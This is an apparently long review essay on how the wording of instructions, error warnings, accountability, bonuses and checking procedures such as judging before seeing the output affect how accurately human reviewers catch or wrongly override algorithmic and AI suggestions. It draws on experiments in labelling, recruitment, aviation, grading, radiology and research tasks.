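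An organisation that has scored its reviewers against an undisclosed rule will see a similar effect when it discloses the rule. Its reviewers will appear to become much more accurate. Some of that improvement will be real, because their decisions will be more consistent. The rest will come from reviewers replacing a reasonable interpretation with the organisation's.

### Longer instructions, pictures and examples

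The rules were several times as long as the standard, so the participants may simply have benefited from more text. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, tested instructions of different lengths on a harder task, in which annotators outlined surgical instruments in frames from videos of keyhole operations. The annotators were 156 professionals from four labelling companies and 708 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worked from one of three sets of slides:

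- The shortest set had 168 words and covered the most common situations.
- A longer set had 446 words. It added counterexamples and uncommon situations, such as text that covers part of the image.
- The longest set had 961 words. It added pictures, and also covered rare situations.

Many annotators labelled the same 234 frames, for a total of 14,040 labelled images. The researchers counted an annotation as a severe error if it did not overlap with the instrument it should have marked.

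The additional text in the 446-word version made no measurable difference. Across the four companies and Mechanical Turk, the median change in severe errors was a 0.4% increase. The version with pictures reduced severe errors at all five, by 14% to 52% compared with the 446-word version. Compared with the shortest version, it multiplied the odds of a severe error by 0.37, which would lower a one-in-three chance to about 16%.

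Annotators improved mainly on difficult images, such as those that were badly lit or showed instruments crossing. Once they had found an instrument, they outlined it about equally well whichever instructions they had. The pictures in the instructions therefore seem to have helped people recognise the instruments.

The pictures may not explain all of the improvement, because the version that added them also added 515 words and the rare situations. The researchers also didn't assign the instructions at random. To stop information from leaking between groups, they ran the three versions in the same order at all five providers, with new annotators each time and at least ten days in between. Something else may have changed over those weeks, but it would have had to change at every provider and only before the last version, so the pictures remain the more likely explanation.

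In a survey of 298 professional annotators, respondents named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work and thought that both comprehensive text and pictures improved annotation. In the experiment, only pictures did. An employer that asks its reviewers how to improve the manual may therefore get requests for a longer one that would barely improve their accuracy.

In a smaller experiment, additional text helped when it dealt with a mistake people were making. Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, wrote eight versions of a Mechanical Turk task that asked workers to extract information from a picture. One version ignored seven common pieces of advice on writing instructions, and each of the others followed only one. Fifteen workers did each version. None of the seven differed significantly in accuracy from the version that ignored all the advice, but the groups were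 so small that even a difference of 30 percentage points was not significant.

Workers' accuracy did differ between some of the seven versions. The task required a shortened web address, and many workers forgot to shorten it. Accuracy was 50 percentage points higher with a version that named the tool to use, and 40 points higher with one that gave examples of correct answers, than with a version that only made each question answerable on its own.

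Wu and Quinn also found that when the instruction explained in detail which answers the client would reject, the share of workers who took the job after looking at it was 45 percentage points lower than for the version that ignored all the advice. They attribute this to length, since the explanation made the instruction 199 words long, about twice as long as the other versions. An employed reviewer can't turn down a case over long instructions, but may skim them.

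Yet workers often need this information. In a sample of 135 real tasks from the site, 77% of clients had not explained how they would decide whether to accept an answer.

Annotators seem to benefit from instructions that settle a specific doubt, such as whether a ramp needs a handrail, and from examples of difficult cases. A sample CV with the Magister marked might help the recruiters more than another page about the importance of qualifications.

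### Asking for facts or for a judgement

When a rule is clear, it seems that an organisation could simplify the task further by asking people only whether certain facts are present and letting software work out whether the case breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this leads to the same decisions as asking people directly if the rule is broken.

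The researchers wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code listed three features that would break it, such as high sugar content for the meal policy. Each code had 2,000 photographs or texts, and 20 Mechanical Turk workers labelled each item under each of two conditions.

In the factual condition, workers stated whether each of the three features was present. They didn't see the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker answered yes for any feature. In the other condition, workers read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their decision.

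Workers found more violations under all four codes when they answered the factual questions, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap was widest for debatable items. Among the meals on which at least 20% of the workers in the factual condition disagreed with the rest, 63% received significantly different verdicts under the two conditions.

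Combining three answers could produce some of this difference by itself. If a worker wrongly answers yes to each of the three questions 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 14% of harmless items would get at least one yes. But workers who judged violations directly also selected 11 of the 12 features less often, which suggests that combining the answers is not the whole explanation. This evidence is not conclusive, because someone who has just decided that a meal follows the policy has little reason to select a feature that would break it.

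The researchers ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that workers who saw the rule knew more about the situation. They told another group about the context, for instance that the clothes were for an office or a school, but asked only the factual questions. The verdicts derived from this group's answers still differed significantly from the direct judgements.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a decision could harm someone. A wrong answer to a factual question, by contrast, is only an inaccurate description. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* gives the forum as an example: workers were more likely to say that a text contained negative comments about personal characteristics, such as religion, than to say that it broke the rule against them.

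The wording of the question could therefore change how often a moderator overrides software that flags posts. A moderator asked "Does this post contain obscene language?" would probably confirm more flags than one asked "Does this post break our rule against obscene language?" Whether the additional overrides under the second question are corrected errors or wrongful overrides depends on the reference answer.

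In both experiments, people who worked from a list of features found more violations or barriers than people who made an overall judgement. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the overall judgement as correct, so the list looks too harsh, while Laux and colleagues treat the list as correct, so the overall judgement looks too lenient. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained AI models on the factual labels and tested them against people's direct judgements, accuracy fell as much as if they had added 20% to 40% random noise to the training labels.

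The two studies are not fully comparable, because Balagopalan and colleagues' workers judged violations of a stated rule, while Laux and colleagues' participants were given only an aim. Still, an organisation has to decide which decisions count as correct before it can tell which wording produces fewer errors. If applicants or users must be able to predict a decision, there is a strong case for the list. If the organisation wants the decisions people would reach after considering the whole case, it should ask reviewers for that judgement.

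The experiment also shows that a list of features may not be a clear rule. According to Scientific American, the dress code prohibited a "short skirt", but the workers had to decide how short was too short. The 2 cm limit for doorsteps leaves less room for interpretation, although even the full rules in Laux and colleagues' experiment required ramps to be "easy to use". To get the advantages of a rule, instruction writers have to find a feature that reviewers can see or measure in the material they have.

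### When a standard should do better

When cases are rare or varied, a rule is more likely to give the wrong answer even if the reviewer applies it correctly. Laux and colleagues' error rates give a rough idea of how many such cases a rule can tolerate. Suppose that reviewers misapply a rule in 14.4% of cases and would get 25.1% wrong under a standard. Let m be the share of cases in which the rule itself gives the wrong answer. In a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer who misapplies a wrong rule is right by accident, so the final error rate under the rule is:

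m(1 − 0.144) + (1 − m)0.144 = 0.144 + 0.712m

This is lower than 25.1% as long as m is below about 15%. Entrances to public buildings are fairly similar, so a good rule may stay well under that limit. Applicants for a marketing post vary more, with foreign degrees, career breaks and unusual previous jobs, so a rigid rule about qualifications could quickly exceed it. The employer could use a rule for ordinary cases and a standard for the others, for example "Require a master's degree; for any title not on this list, decide whether the course was equivalent." A new kind of degree would then not automatically produce an error.

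Another reason to prefer a standard is that, as Laux and colleagues suggest, expert reviewers may do better under one because they can make more use of what they know. If a bank tells its loan officers to refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year, an experienced officer can no longer approve a customer whose only missed payment was due to the bank's own mistake, even though approval would be the better decision.

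None of these experiments compared rules and standards among experts in the subject. The professionals in Rädsch and colleagues' experiment were experienced at labelling, but they were not surgeons. Their odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of the Mechanical Turk workers, yet pictures still reduced their severe errors by a median of 34%, compared with 14% for the Mechanical Turk workers. Experience with a type of work evidently doesn't remove the need for concrete criteria, but it might if the reviewer already knows what the instructions would have to explain, as a surgeon knows what the instruments look like.

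Two careful reviewers can disagree about whether a sarcastic comment is disrespectful without either making a mistake. A rule can make them agree by fixing one interpretation in advance. This is an advantage if people in the same position should receive the same decision, but a disadvantage if the organisation wants to know how different people see the comment. In an experiment, scoring such cases against a single reference answer will favour the rule, because every other interpretation counts as an error.

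Researchers can measure agreement between annotators instead, as *Disambiguating sentiment annotation* does for a collection of texts that are deliberately hard to interpret. But high agreement doesn't show that an instruction is good. If a rule omits the Magister, the recruiters may all reject the same qualified applicant.

A standard can also make it harder to judge reviewers fairly afterwards. An auditor who knows that a borrower has defaulted may conclude that the loan was obviously imprudent, even though it looked reasonable when the officer approved it. Laux and colleagues note that this hindsight bias may be harder to deal with under standards. With a rule, the auditor can check whether the facts it specifies were present at the time.

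### From labelling to reviewing an algorithm

An instruction that makes people better at labelling may still not make it worthwhile to have them review an algorithm. Suppose that reviewers look at each entrance afresh, ignore the algorithm's label and enter their own. The final error rate is then simply the reviewers' error rate. If they label as accurately as Laux and colleagues' participants, they will reduce errors only if the algorithm is wrong in more than 14.4% of cases under the rules, or more than 25.1% under the standard:

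| Errors in 1,000 photographs | No review | Review with rules | Review with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm wrong in 30% of cases | 300 | 144 | 251 |
| Algorithm wrong in 20% of cases | 200 | 144 | 251 |
| Algorithm wrong in 5% of cases | 50 | 144 | 251 |

When an algorithm is wrong in 20% of cases, whether review helps or harms depends on how the criterion is worded. If the algorithm is wrong in only 5% of cases, reviewers who judge every case afresh make decisions much less accurate, even with the clearer instruction. To avoid this, they would have to limit overrides to cases where they had strong evidence of an error.

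Most reviewers will not ignore the algorithm's label. If they accept it whenever they are unsure, they will make fewer wrongful overrides than these figures suggest but also miss more of the algorithm's errors. A clear rule could make them less dependent on the algorithm, because a missing handrail gives them a definite reason to disagree. But the rule will have no effect on a reviewer who sees "barrier-free" on the screen and doesn't look for the handrail. The labelling experiments can't show which case is more common.

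In *Improving annotation quality*, Beck (2025) studied a task closer to review, in which annotators checked labels that a machine had already assigned. Annotators who were more sceptical of AI judged these labels more accurately. Annotators were also less likely to correct a label if reporting an error required them to supply the right value. A detailed rule could similarly discourage corrections if reviewers have to work through it before they override the algorithm but can accept its answer with one click.

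## Telling reviewers about system errors, responsibility and reward

A clear criterion does not help a reviewer who accepts the software's answer without checking it. An organisation can try to change this by adding a few sentences to the instructions that warn reviewers that the software makes mistakes, tell them that they are responsible for the decision, or promise them more money for good work. None of these messages helps a reviewer recognise a particular error, so they can only work by getting reviewers to check more or to disagree more readily.

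### A warning and a reminder of responsibility

Kupfer and colleagues tested the first two of these in the Graz recruitment experiment. Of the 93 participants, 28 read only the basic description of the dashboard, 33 also read a warning that errors might occur, and 32 also read that they were responsible for the selection. Everyone filled two posts, first head of marketing and then branch manager of a psychosocial facility. Each post had ten applicants, with the same kinds of planted error in both batches.

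The screen that opened when participants clicked an applicant's name led to three detail pages, on education, abilities and personality, so each post had 30 detail pages. The times in this table are the sums of the average times for all screens beyond the first:

| | Basic description | Warning | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second post | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
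| Seconds beyond the first screen, first post | 310 | 231 | 286 |
| Seconds beyond the first screen, second post | 344 | 337 | 334 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first post | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second post | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of the decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

For the first post, the warned group opened nearly twice as many detail pages as the group with the basic description. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations (Cohen's d, which is not the d′ of signal detection theory). But the warned group did not choose significantly better applicants for either post, and its choices for the second post were slightly worse on average.

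For the second post, the significant differences were in the use of the chatbot transcripts. The warned group spent 32 seconds on them, compared with 15 seconds in the group with the basic description. The warning asked participants to check "all relevant information" without hinting where errors were likely, so they did some of their extra checking in the transcripts, which could not reveal a planted error.

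The warned group nevertheless rated its own decisions significantly higher than the group with the basic description did. This rating is a poor measure of quality, because two of its four questions are about whether participants considered all the information and whether they accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked. People who have just read that they must check are likely to rate themselves well on both. An employer who surveyed its recruiters after introducing such a warning could easily conclude that their decisions had improved even if they had not.

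The statement of responsibility made no significant difference to checking, to the choices or to participants' ratings of the choices. Participants who received it had taken it in, though, as they agreed more strongly than the group with the basic description that they had checked because they felt responsible (3.5 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale).

### What the experiment could have missed

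The experiment was too small to show that a warning has no effect on decisions. Kupfer and colleagues calculated that 90 participants would be enough to detect a d of 0.4, but they would have needed about 100 people in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference that size between two groups. With about 30 per group, they could reliably detect only a d of at least roughly 0.74, or about 0.6 more correct applicants. The group with the basic description already chose 4.1 of the 5 right applicants for the first post, so a warning would have had to remove about two thirds of the remaining mistakes for its effect to be reliably detected.

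A realistic effect would probably be smaller. Participants who opened more detail pages for the first post also tended to choose better applicants (a correlation of 0.49). If opening more pages caused the better choices, the seven extra pages that the warned group opened would add roughly a quarter of a correct applicant. The observed difference was 0.29, close to that estimate, but there was no such gain for the second post. Together, the results for the two posts are compatible with either a small benefit or none.

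The evidence that the warning increased checking is also less solid than the number of detail pages suggests. The paper compares the warned group with the group given the basic description on time, clicks and pages, at three levels of the dashboard and for two posts, which makes 18 comparisons. Four were significant, and three of those measure the same behavior, the use of the transcripts for the second post.

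Kupfer and colleagues write that the warned group tended to score higher on all the indicators at all levels, but their table contradicts this. For the first post, the warned group averaged 121 seconds on the applicants' main pages, compared with 234 seconds for the group given the basic description. A gap that large would normally be significant in groups of this size, yet the paper reports no significant difference in time, so one of the figures may be a misprint. If both are right, the warned participants clicked through more pages but spent less time reading.

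The researchers also excluded four people who had been unusually quick on both posts. This is a common way to remove careless participants, but in a study of automation bias, someone who quickly copies the five highest scores may be showing the behaviour the study is meant to measure.

### People who already know that the system makes mistakes

*Automation*, a final report to NASA by Skitka, describes two experiments in which students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. An automated aid announced events and recommended which button to press. The experimenters told every participant who worked with the aid that it could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the map and gauges were always right. Following an instruction that the gauges contradicted was therefore clearly a mistake.

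In the first experiment, half of the 80 students had the aid. The aid failed to announce six events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 among those without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and participants followed 3.92 of them on average.

On average, participants underestimated the aid, thinking that 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. They already knew the aid could be wrong, so a reminder would have added nothing. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), but they gave their estimates afterwards, so noticing more errors may have lowered their opinion of the aid. The aid still helped overall, since participants responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events with it, compared with 83.7 without it.

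The second experiment compared three instructions given to 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs:

| Instruction | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the map and gauges | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid against the map and gauges | 3.31 |
| You must check, with an explanation of the two errors people make with such aids | 2.59 |

The explanation covered omission errors and commission errors, and how to avoid each. Participants who received it followed significantly fewer wrong instructions than either of the other groups, while the "can" and "must" groups did not differ significantly. The "must" group and the group given the explanation were both ordered to check, so the explanation itself probably accounts for the difference between them. It described how people go wrong when they use an aid, which is more specific than a warning that the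 aid can fail.

Participants with the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the explanation did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. A wrong instruction gives the reviewer something to check at a particular moment, whereas noticing an event that the aid has missed requires constant attention. Skitka doesn't report how often each group ignored correct instructions, so the explanation may have led participants to override more of them, which would offset part of the gain.

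A warning about system errors is supposed to make reviewers more sceptical. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports, and measured both missed errors and wrongful overrides. Sceptical participants judged the suggestions more accurately. However, the study measured scepticism in a survey a week earlier rather than inducing it, and people who are already sceptical may differ in other ways from people who become wary after reading a warning.

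None of these experiments warned reviewers about a language model's accuracy and then measured both types of error. Beck and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but they varied other things, including pay and the work required to make a correction, and the suggestions only appeared to come from an AI system. Organisations that put "AI can make mistakes" above a chatbot's draft therefore have little direct evidence on whether the notice helps reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

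### Responsible for what, and to whom

Earlier research gave Kupfer and colleagues good reason to expect that responsibility would matter. They summarise a flight simulation in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants checked the automated system more and made fewer errors associated with automation bias.

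The result did not carry over to professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. Accountability imposed by the experimenters did not significantly change the pilots' performance, but later analyses found a difference associated with how accountable the pilots felt. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also reported their results in terms of subjects who felt accountable.

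The effect of feeling accountable is harder to judge than the effect of an instruction, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. In Skitka's first experiment, participants who said that the aid had let them off-load responsibility also followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). They said this after the flights, so some may have been explaining mistakes they knew they had made.

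Kupfer and colleagues suggest another reason their own text had no effect. Some research on judgement has found that people perform better when they are responsible for how they decide, but not when they are responsible for the outcome. Suppose a bank tells a loan officer she will have to answer for every customer who defaults. She can't control whether a customer loses his job next year, and if she is worried about blame, approving whatever the software approves gives her an excuse. If the bank instead tells her she will have to explain how she checked each applicant's income, she has to check it, whether or not the customer defaults.

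This explanation of why process accountability could work better is sensible, but it doesn't fit the two experiments well. The Graz participants read that they were responsible for the decision and that they would answer questions about their reasoning. The second part is accountability for the process, yet the text had no measurable effect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did find a benefit, but from accountability for performance and accuracy, which are closer to outcomes.

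Another explanation, which Kupfer and colleagues also mention, is that people in experiments expect to be evaluated anyway. A student in a university computer room may already feel watched, so another sentence about responsibility adds little. A reviewer who has processed thousands of cases without anyone asking about them may react more strongly to being told that someone will. Wilkins points out in a thesis that much of the research on accountability has studied people dealing with other people, so it is uncertain how far its findings apply to people working with automation.

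If an employer tries process accountability but asks for reasons only when a reviewer departs from the software, accepting a wrong answer takes less work than correcting it. Beck and colleagues' participants corrected less when each correction took extra work. Asking for a short reason on a random sample of all decisions, including acceptances, would avoid this imbalance, although none of these experiments tested this approach.

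### Harsh marks from an algorithm

Instructions also tell reviewers where an output came from. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether this information alone changes which errors people correct. They recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece and showed each one a student's exercise in the subject they taught. The exercise came with a suggested mark of five out of ten and a list stating which of the answer's five parts were correct.

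The suggested mark was always five, which was wrong in both versions. It was too harsh in one, where four of the five parts were correct and the fair mark was eight, and too lenient in the other, where only one part was correct and the fair mark was two. Goulas and colleagues told teachers, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or from an algorithm, then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the suggested mark would be three points away in either version.

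| | Average distance, "from a colleague" | Average distance, "from an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Suggestion too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers removed about 54% of the three-point error if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and about 47% if they thought it came from an algorithm. When it was too lenient, they removed about 36% for a colleague and 40% for an algorithm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These averages come from the study's results table, which the news site Silicon Canals compares with the slightly different figures in its text.

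Goulas and colleagues report a 22% larger gap for harsh marks, based on a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers. The plain averages differ by about 14%. On either figure, the source of the mark mattered less than the suggestion itself. Teachers who believed that a colleague had set the mark were also well over a point away from the fair one, although they had the information they needed.

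The study found that teachers corrected lenient marks "equally well", but this means only that the source made no detectable difference. They corrected lenient marks less than harsh ones. Silicon Canals suggests that teachers tend to raise marks, which moves a harsh mark closer to a fair mark of eight but a lenient mark further from a fair mark of two. The fair mark also assumes that all five parts count equally, so a teacher who gave some credit for effort would appear to have missed part of a lenient error.

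After marking, teachers rated the colleague or algorithm on qualities such as ability and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues conclude that a harsh mark made the algorithm seem competent, and that teachers therefore changed the mark less. This conclusion is open to doubt because the ratings came after the marking, and a teacher who has just accepted a mark has a reason to say that its source was competent.

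On a scale from −5 to 5, the teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03. Megalokonomou told PsyPost that distrust had not made teachers more vigilant and that "if anything, it went the other way" (reported by Dolan, 2026, in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). The averages fit the first claim, but the second would require evidence that the more distrustful teachers deferred more, which averages can't provide. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the sceptical participants caught more errors.

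A general warning might therefore do nothing about the worst problem, since people can distrust an algorithm and still think its strict verdicts must be well founded. If an organisation knows that its software tends to be too strict, it would make more sense to tell reviewers, "The software often gives too few points for unusual but correct answers." The experiment didn't test such a sentence. It also included no correct suggestions, so it can't show whether the teachers who corrected the most would have changed correct marks as well.

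### Paying people to decide for themselves

Paying people for accuracy improved it only slightly in Laux and colleagues' labelling experiment. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' much larger experiment, where people checked suggestions they believed came from an AI system.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that such bonuses reward the wrong thing. A reviewer who accepts a correct answer without thinking earns as much as one who works it out, and saves the effort. In their model, a rational reviewer accepts the algorithm's answer whenever:

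algorithm's chance of being right ≥ reviewer's own chance of being right − effort cost / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a correct decision earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing, and the reviewer would pay 1p to avoid the effort of working out a case. The last term is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. A reviewer who would be right 80% of the time does best to accept the decisions of an algorithm that is right only 65% of the time. She misses errors, but she isn't biased or confused about how good the algorithm is, so a warning that it is right only 65% of the time would not change her decision.

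Higher stakes reduce the problem. If the reviewer also loses 6p for a wrong decision, the last term falls to about 8 points, and she will work out the case herself. This suggests that responsibility for outcomes could help, provided the reviewer is more accurate than the algorithm. Holstein and colleagues instead propose paying a bonus for correct answers that people work out themselves. In the model, the bonus should equal the effort cost divided by the reviewer's chance of being right, or 1.25p in the first example.

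They tested the idea on 180 people in the United States, with 60 in each group. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph they saw an AI system's answer and how confident it was, and chose either to accept the answer or to solve the task themselves. The researchers explained one of three payment schemes and excluded anyone who twice failed a test of whether they understood it:

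- Ordinary pay was 6p for every correct answer.
- The fixed bonus scheme paid 3p for every correct answer, plus 3p if the participant had chosen to solve the task.
- The targeted bonus scheme also paid 3p for every correct answer, plus 6p for solving the task, but only on photographs where the AI system had low confidence.

| | Ordinary pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without solving, AI better than people | 73% | 30% | 52% |
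| Accepted without solving, people better than AI | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Correct, AI better than people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Correct, people better than AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI system's answer outright, even on photographs where the system was more accurate than they were. Yet their accuracy on those photographs rose. Many participants evidently chose to solve the task and then entered the answer the system had shown them. Some who received the fixed bonus said they did this for the money, although people who reached the same answer on their own would look identical in the data. Choosing to solve a task is therefore a poor measure of independent judgement when an organisation pays people to do it.

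The design suggests that the AI system was right on all the photographs where it did better than people and wrong on all those where people did better. If so, the table also gives both error rates. The targeted bonus would then have raised the detection rate from 50% to 57% and lowered the wrongful override rate from 19% to 13%, which would be a gain in sensitivity. The bonus may have helped partly as a signal, because it drew attention to the photographs on which the system was unsure.

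These gains are much less certain than the paper claims. It reports that the targeted bonus significantly improved overall accuracy, with a t statistic of 5.0 for a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would ordinarily give a t of about 0.5, which could easily occur by chance. The improvement where people did better than the AI system (0.25 standard deviations) would not be significant either. The paper gives some participants more weight than others, and its analysis probably treats these weights as additional observations, which would inflate the t statistic. The fall in outright acceptance is large enough to remain significant without this error.

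The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying the average number of photographs by the overall accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 under ordinary pay and 17.0 with the fixed bonus. A hospital might accept fewer cases per hour in return for fewer errors, if errors actually fell. A moderation team that had to clear a fixed number of posts by evening would need more reviewers or have to leave some posts unchecked.

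## Telling reviewers how to check

A recruiter may want to check applicants thoroughly, out of a sense of responsibility or for a bonus, and still not know where to start. A checking procedure tells her what to do and in what order. For the marketing post, it could have five steps:

1. Form a view: read the CV and decide whether the applicant meets the requirements.
2. See the output: uncover the score that the software gave the applicant.
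3. Look for evidence: open the education page and compare the degree with the job description.
4. Decide: accept the score or override it.
5. Record: enter the decision and, after an override, the reason for it.

The Graz dashboard opened with the scores, so recruiters saw them before they could form a view. Telling reviewers to judge first reverses that order. A compulsory delay, or a button that shows the advice only on request, changes how reviewers see the output. Giving them research guidelines or arguments for both possible answers affects how they search for evidence. A rule that reviewers who reject an output must supply the right one applies when they record their decision, but it can also change what they decide, because they know about the extra work beforehand.

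Several of these ideas come from aviation and medicine, where people use checklists before they act. A doctor may also have to take a "diagnostic time-out" or name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) calls such measures cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgements to make people think. It warns that too much interruption can overload people and make their work worse.

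### Judging before seeing the output

People tend to give too much weight to the first answer they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. If a recruiter sees a low score before she reads the CV, she may read it looking for weaknesses. If she has to judge the applicant first, the score can't influence that judgement.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with photographs of meals. They analysed the answers of 199 people from Mechanical Turk, who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that tasted similar but contained fewer. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and explained them. For a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one.

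Some participants saw the advice at once. Others chose for themselves before they saw it, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to get it. The three forcing procedures did not differ significantly from one another, so the researchers mainly report them together:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
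| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing procedures more than tripled the share of wrong suggestions that participants corrected. This alone would have raised accuracy across all meals by almost five percentage points, but accuracy rose by only one. Participants must therefore have done worse on the meals where the AI was right, and the last row of the table gives an estimate of how much worse.

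The published tables cover missed errors but not wrongful overrides, so this rough estimate is the nearest available figure. The difference between 72% and 67% could be due to chance. Some of the mistakes may not have been overrides, because participants who had to click for the advice may never have seen it.

On the meals the AI got wrong, participants who never saw a wrong suggestion did much better than participants who had to think first (49% compared with 27%). Making people pause evidently didn't remove the influence of the wrong answer. But every group was less accurate overall than the AI, which was right on 75% of the meals, so participants would have made fewer errors by accepting every suggestion.

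The forcing procedures also made the system seem more complex, raising its complexity rating from 2.64 to 2.95 out of 5. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by how much they enjoy demanding thinking. The half who enjoy it more followed 57% of wrong suggestions under the procedures, down from 77%. The other half followed 37%, down from 50%, but this drop was not statistically significant. The effect of a procedure could therefore depend on whom an organisation employs.

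These participants knew little about nutrition, and the AI was far better at the task than they were. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists a task close to their normal work, which was to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and mark which of 33 possible findings were present in each. One group saw an AI system's estimates together with the X-ray. The other recorded a provisional diagnosis, clicked a button to reveal the estimates, and could then revise their diagnosis.

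The radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, so they avoided some of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its estimates from the start had slightly better results overall.

Judging first didn't take longer. One likely reason is that the radiologists rarely changed a provisional diagnosis when the AI disagreed, so their second look may have been brief. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found the AI less useful. An employer who introduces this procedure so that disagreements prompt a second look might find that reviewers keep their original answers.

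With only 19 participants in two groups, a few unusually stubborn or trusting radiologists could have affected the result. The form also started with every finding marked as absent, so a radiologist who changed nothing would have matched the reference answers about 93% of the time. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how carefully people check when the default is so often right.

Fogliato and colleagues had expected the AI to influence radiologists more when they saw its output before making their own judgment, but the order had minimal effect for critical or life-threatening findings. The radiologists may look for these conditions themselves whatever the AI shows. If so, instructing them to judge first would help least with these findings, where missed errors are most harmful.

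Earlier experiments with laypeople also gave mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen, in which judging first improved predictions slightly, and one of their own, in which it made no difference. The radiologists in their study followed fewer wrong suggestions when they judged first, which agrees with one of the findings of Buçinca and colleagues.

A reviewer who judges first and then keeps her answer is effectively ignoring the algorithm, like the reviewers who label each entrance from scratch. This procedure makes sense if she is better than the algorithm at these cases, but less sense if she was hired to catch the occasional mistake of a system that usually outperforms her.

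In both experiments, the software hid the advice until the participant had answered. A written instruction to "make up your own mind before looking at the score" would probably have less effect if the score were already on the screen. An employer who wants reviewers to judge first has to change the software as well as the written instructions.

### Looking for evidence after seeing an answer

Many reviewers can't judge a case without research. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether guidelines for that research help people find out if an AI system's answer is right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

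They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through the job site Upwork. Each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Every question had two possible answers. For each one, participants followed the same steps:

- They moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was.
- They read an answer from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, with its reasoning, and moved the slider again.
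- They searched the internet for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems.
- They moved the slider a final time.

The researchers told participants that the AI's answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The AI answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly. The researchers also gave about half of the participants, chosen at random, guidelines in the form of six questions to research. GPT-4 had written these questions about its own answer and marked each as high, medium or low priority. The researchers asked participants to take the guidelines seriously and follow any that seemed useful.

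| Procedure | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Accepting every AI answer | 75% |
| Research after seeing the AI's answer | 74% |
| The same, with guidelines | 73% |
| Research without seeing any AI answer (10 people) | 73% |

The guidelines did not help. The difference of one percentage point could be due to chance, but the spread of the results makes an improvement of more than about one point unlikely. At twenty minutes per question, each participant did 16 hours of research, and on average they did no better than someone who accepted all 48 answers without reading them.

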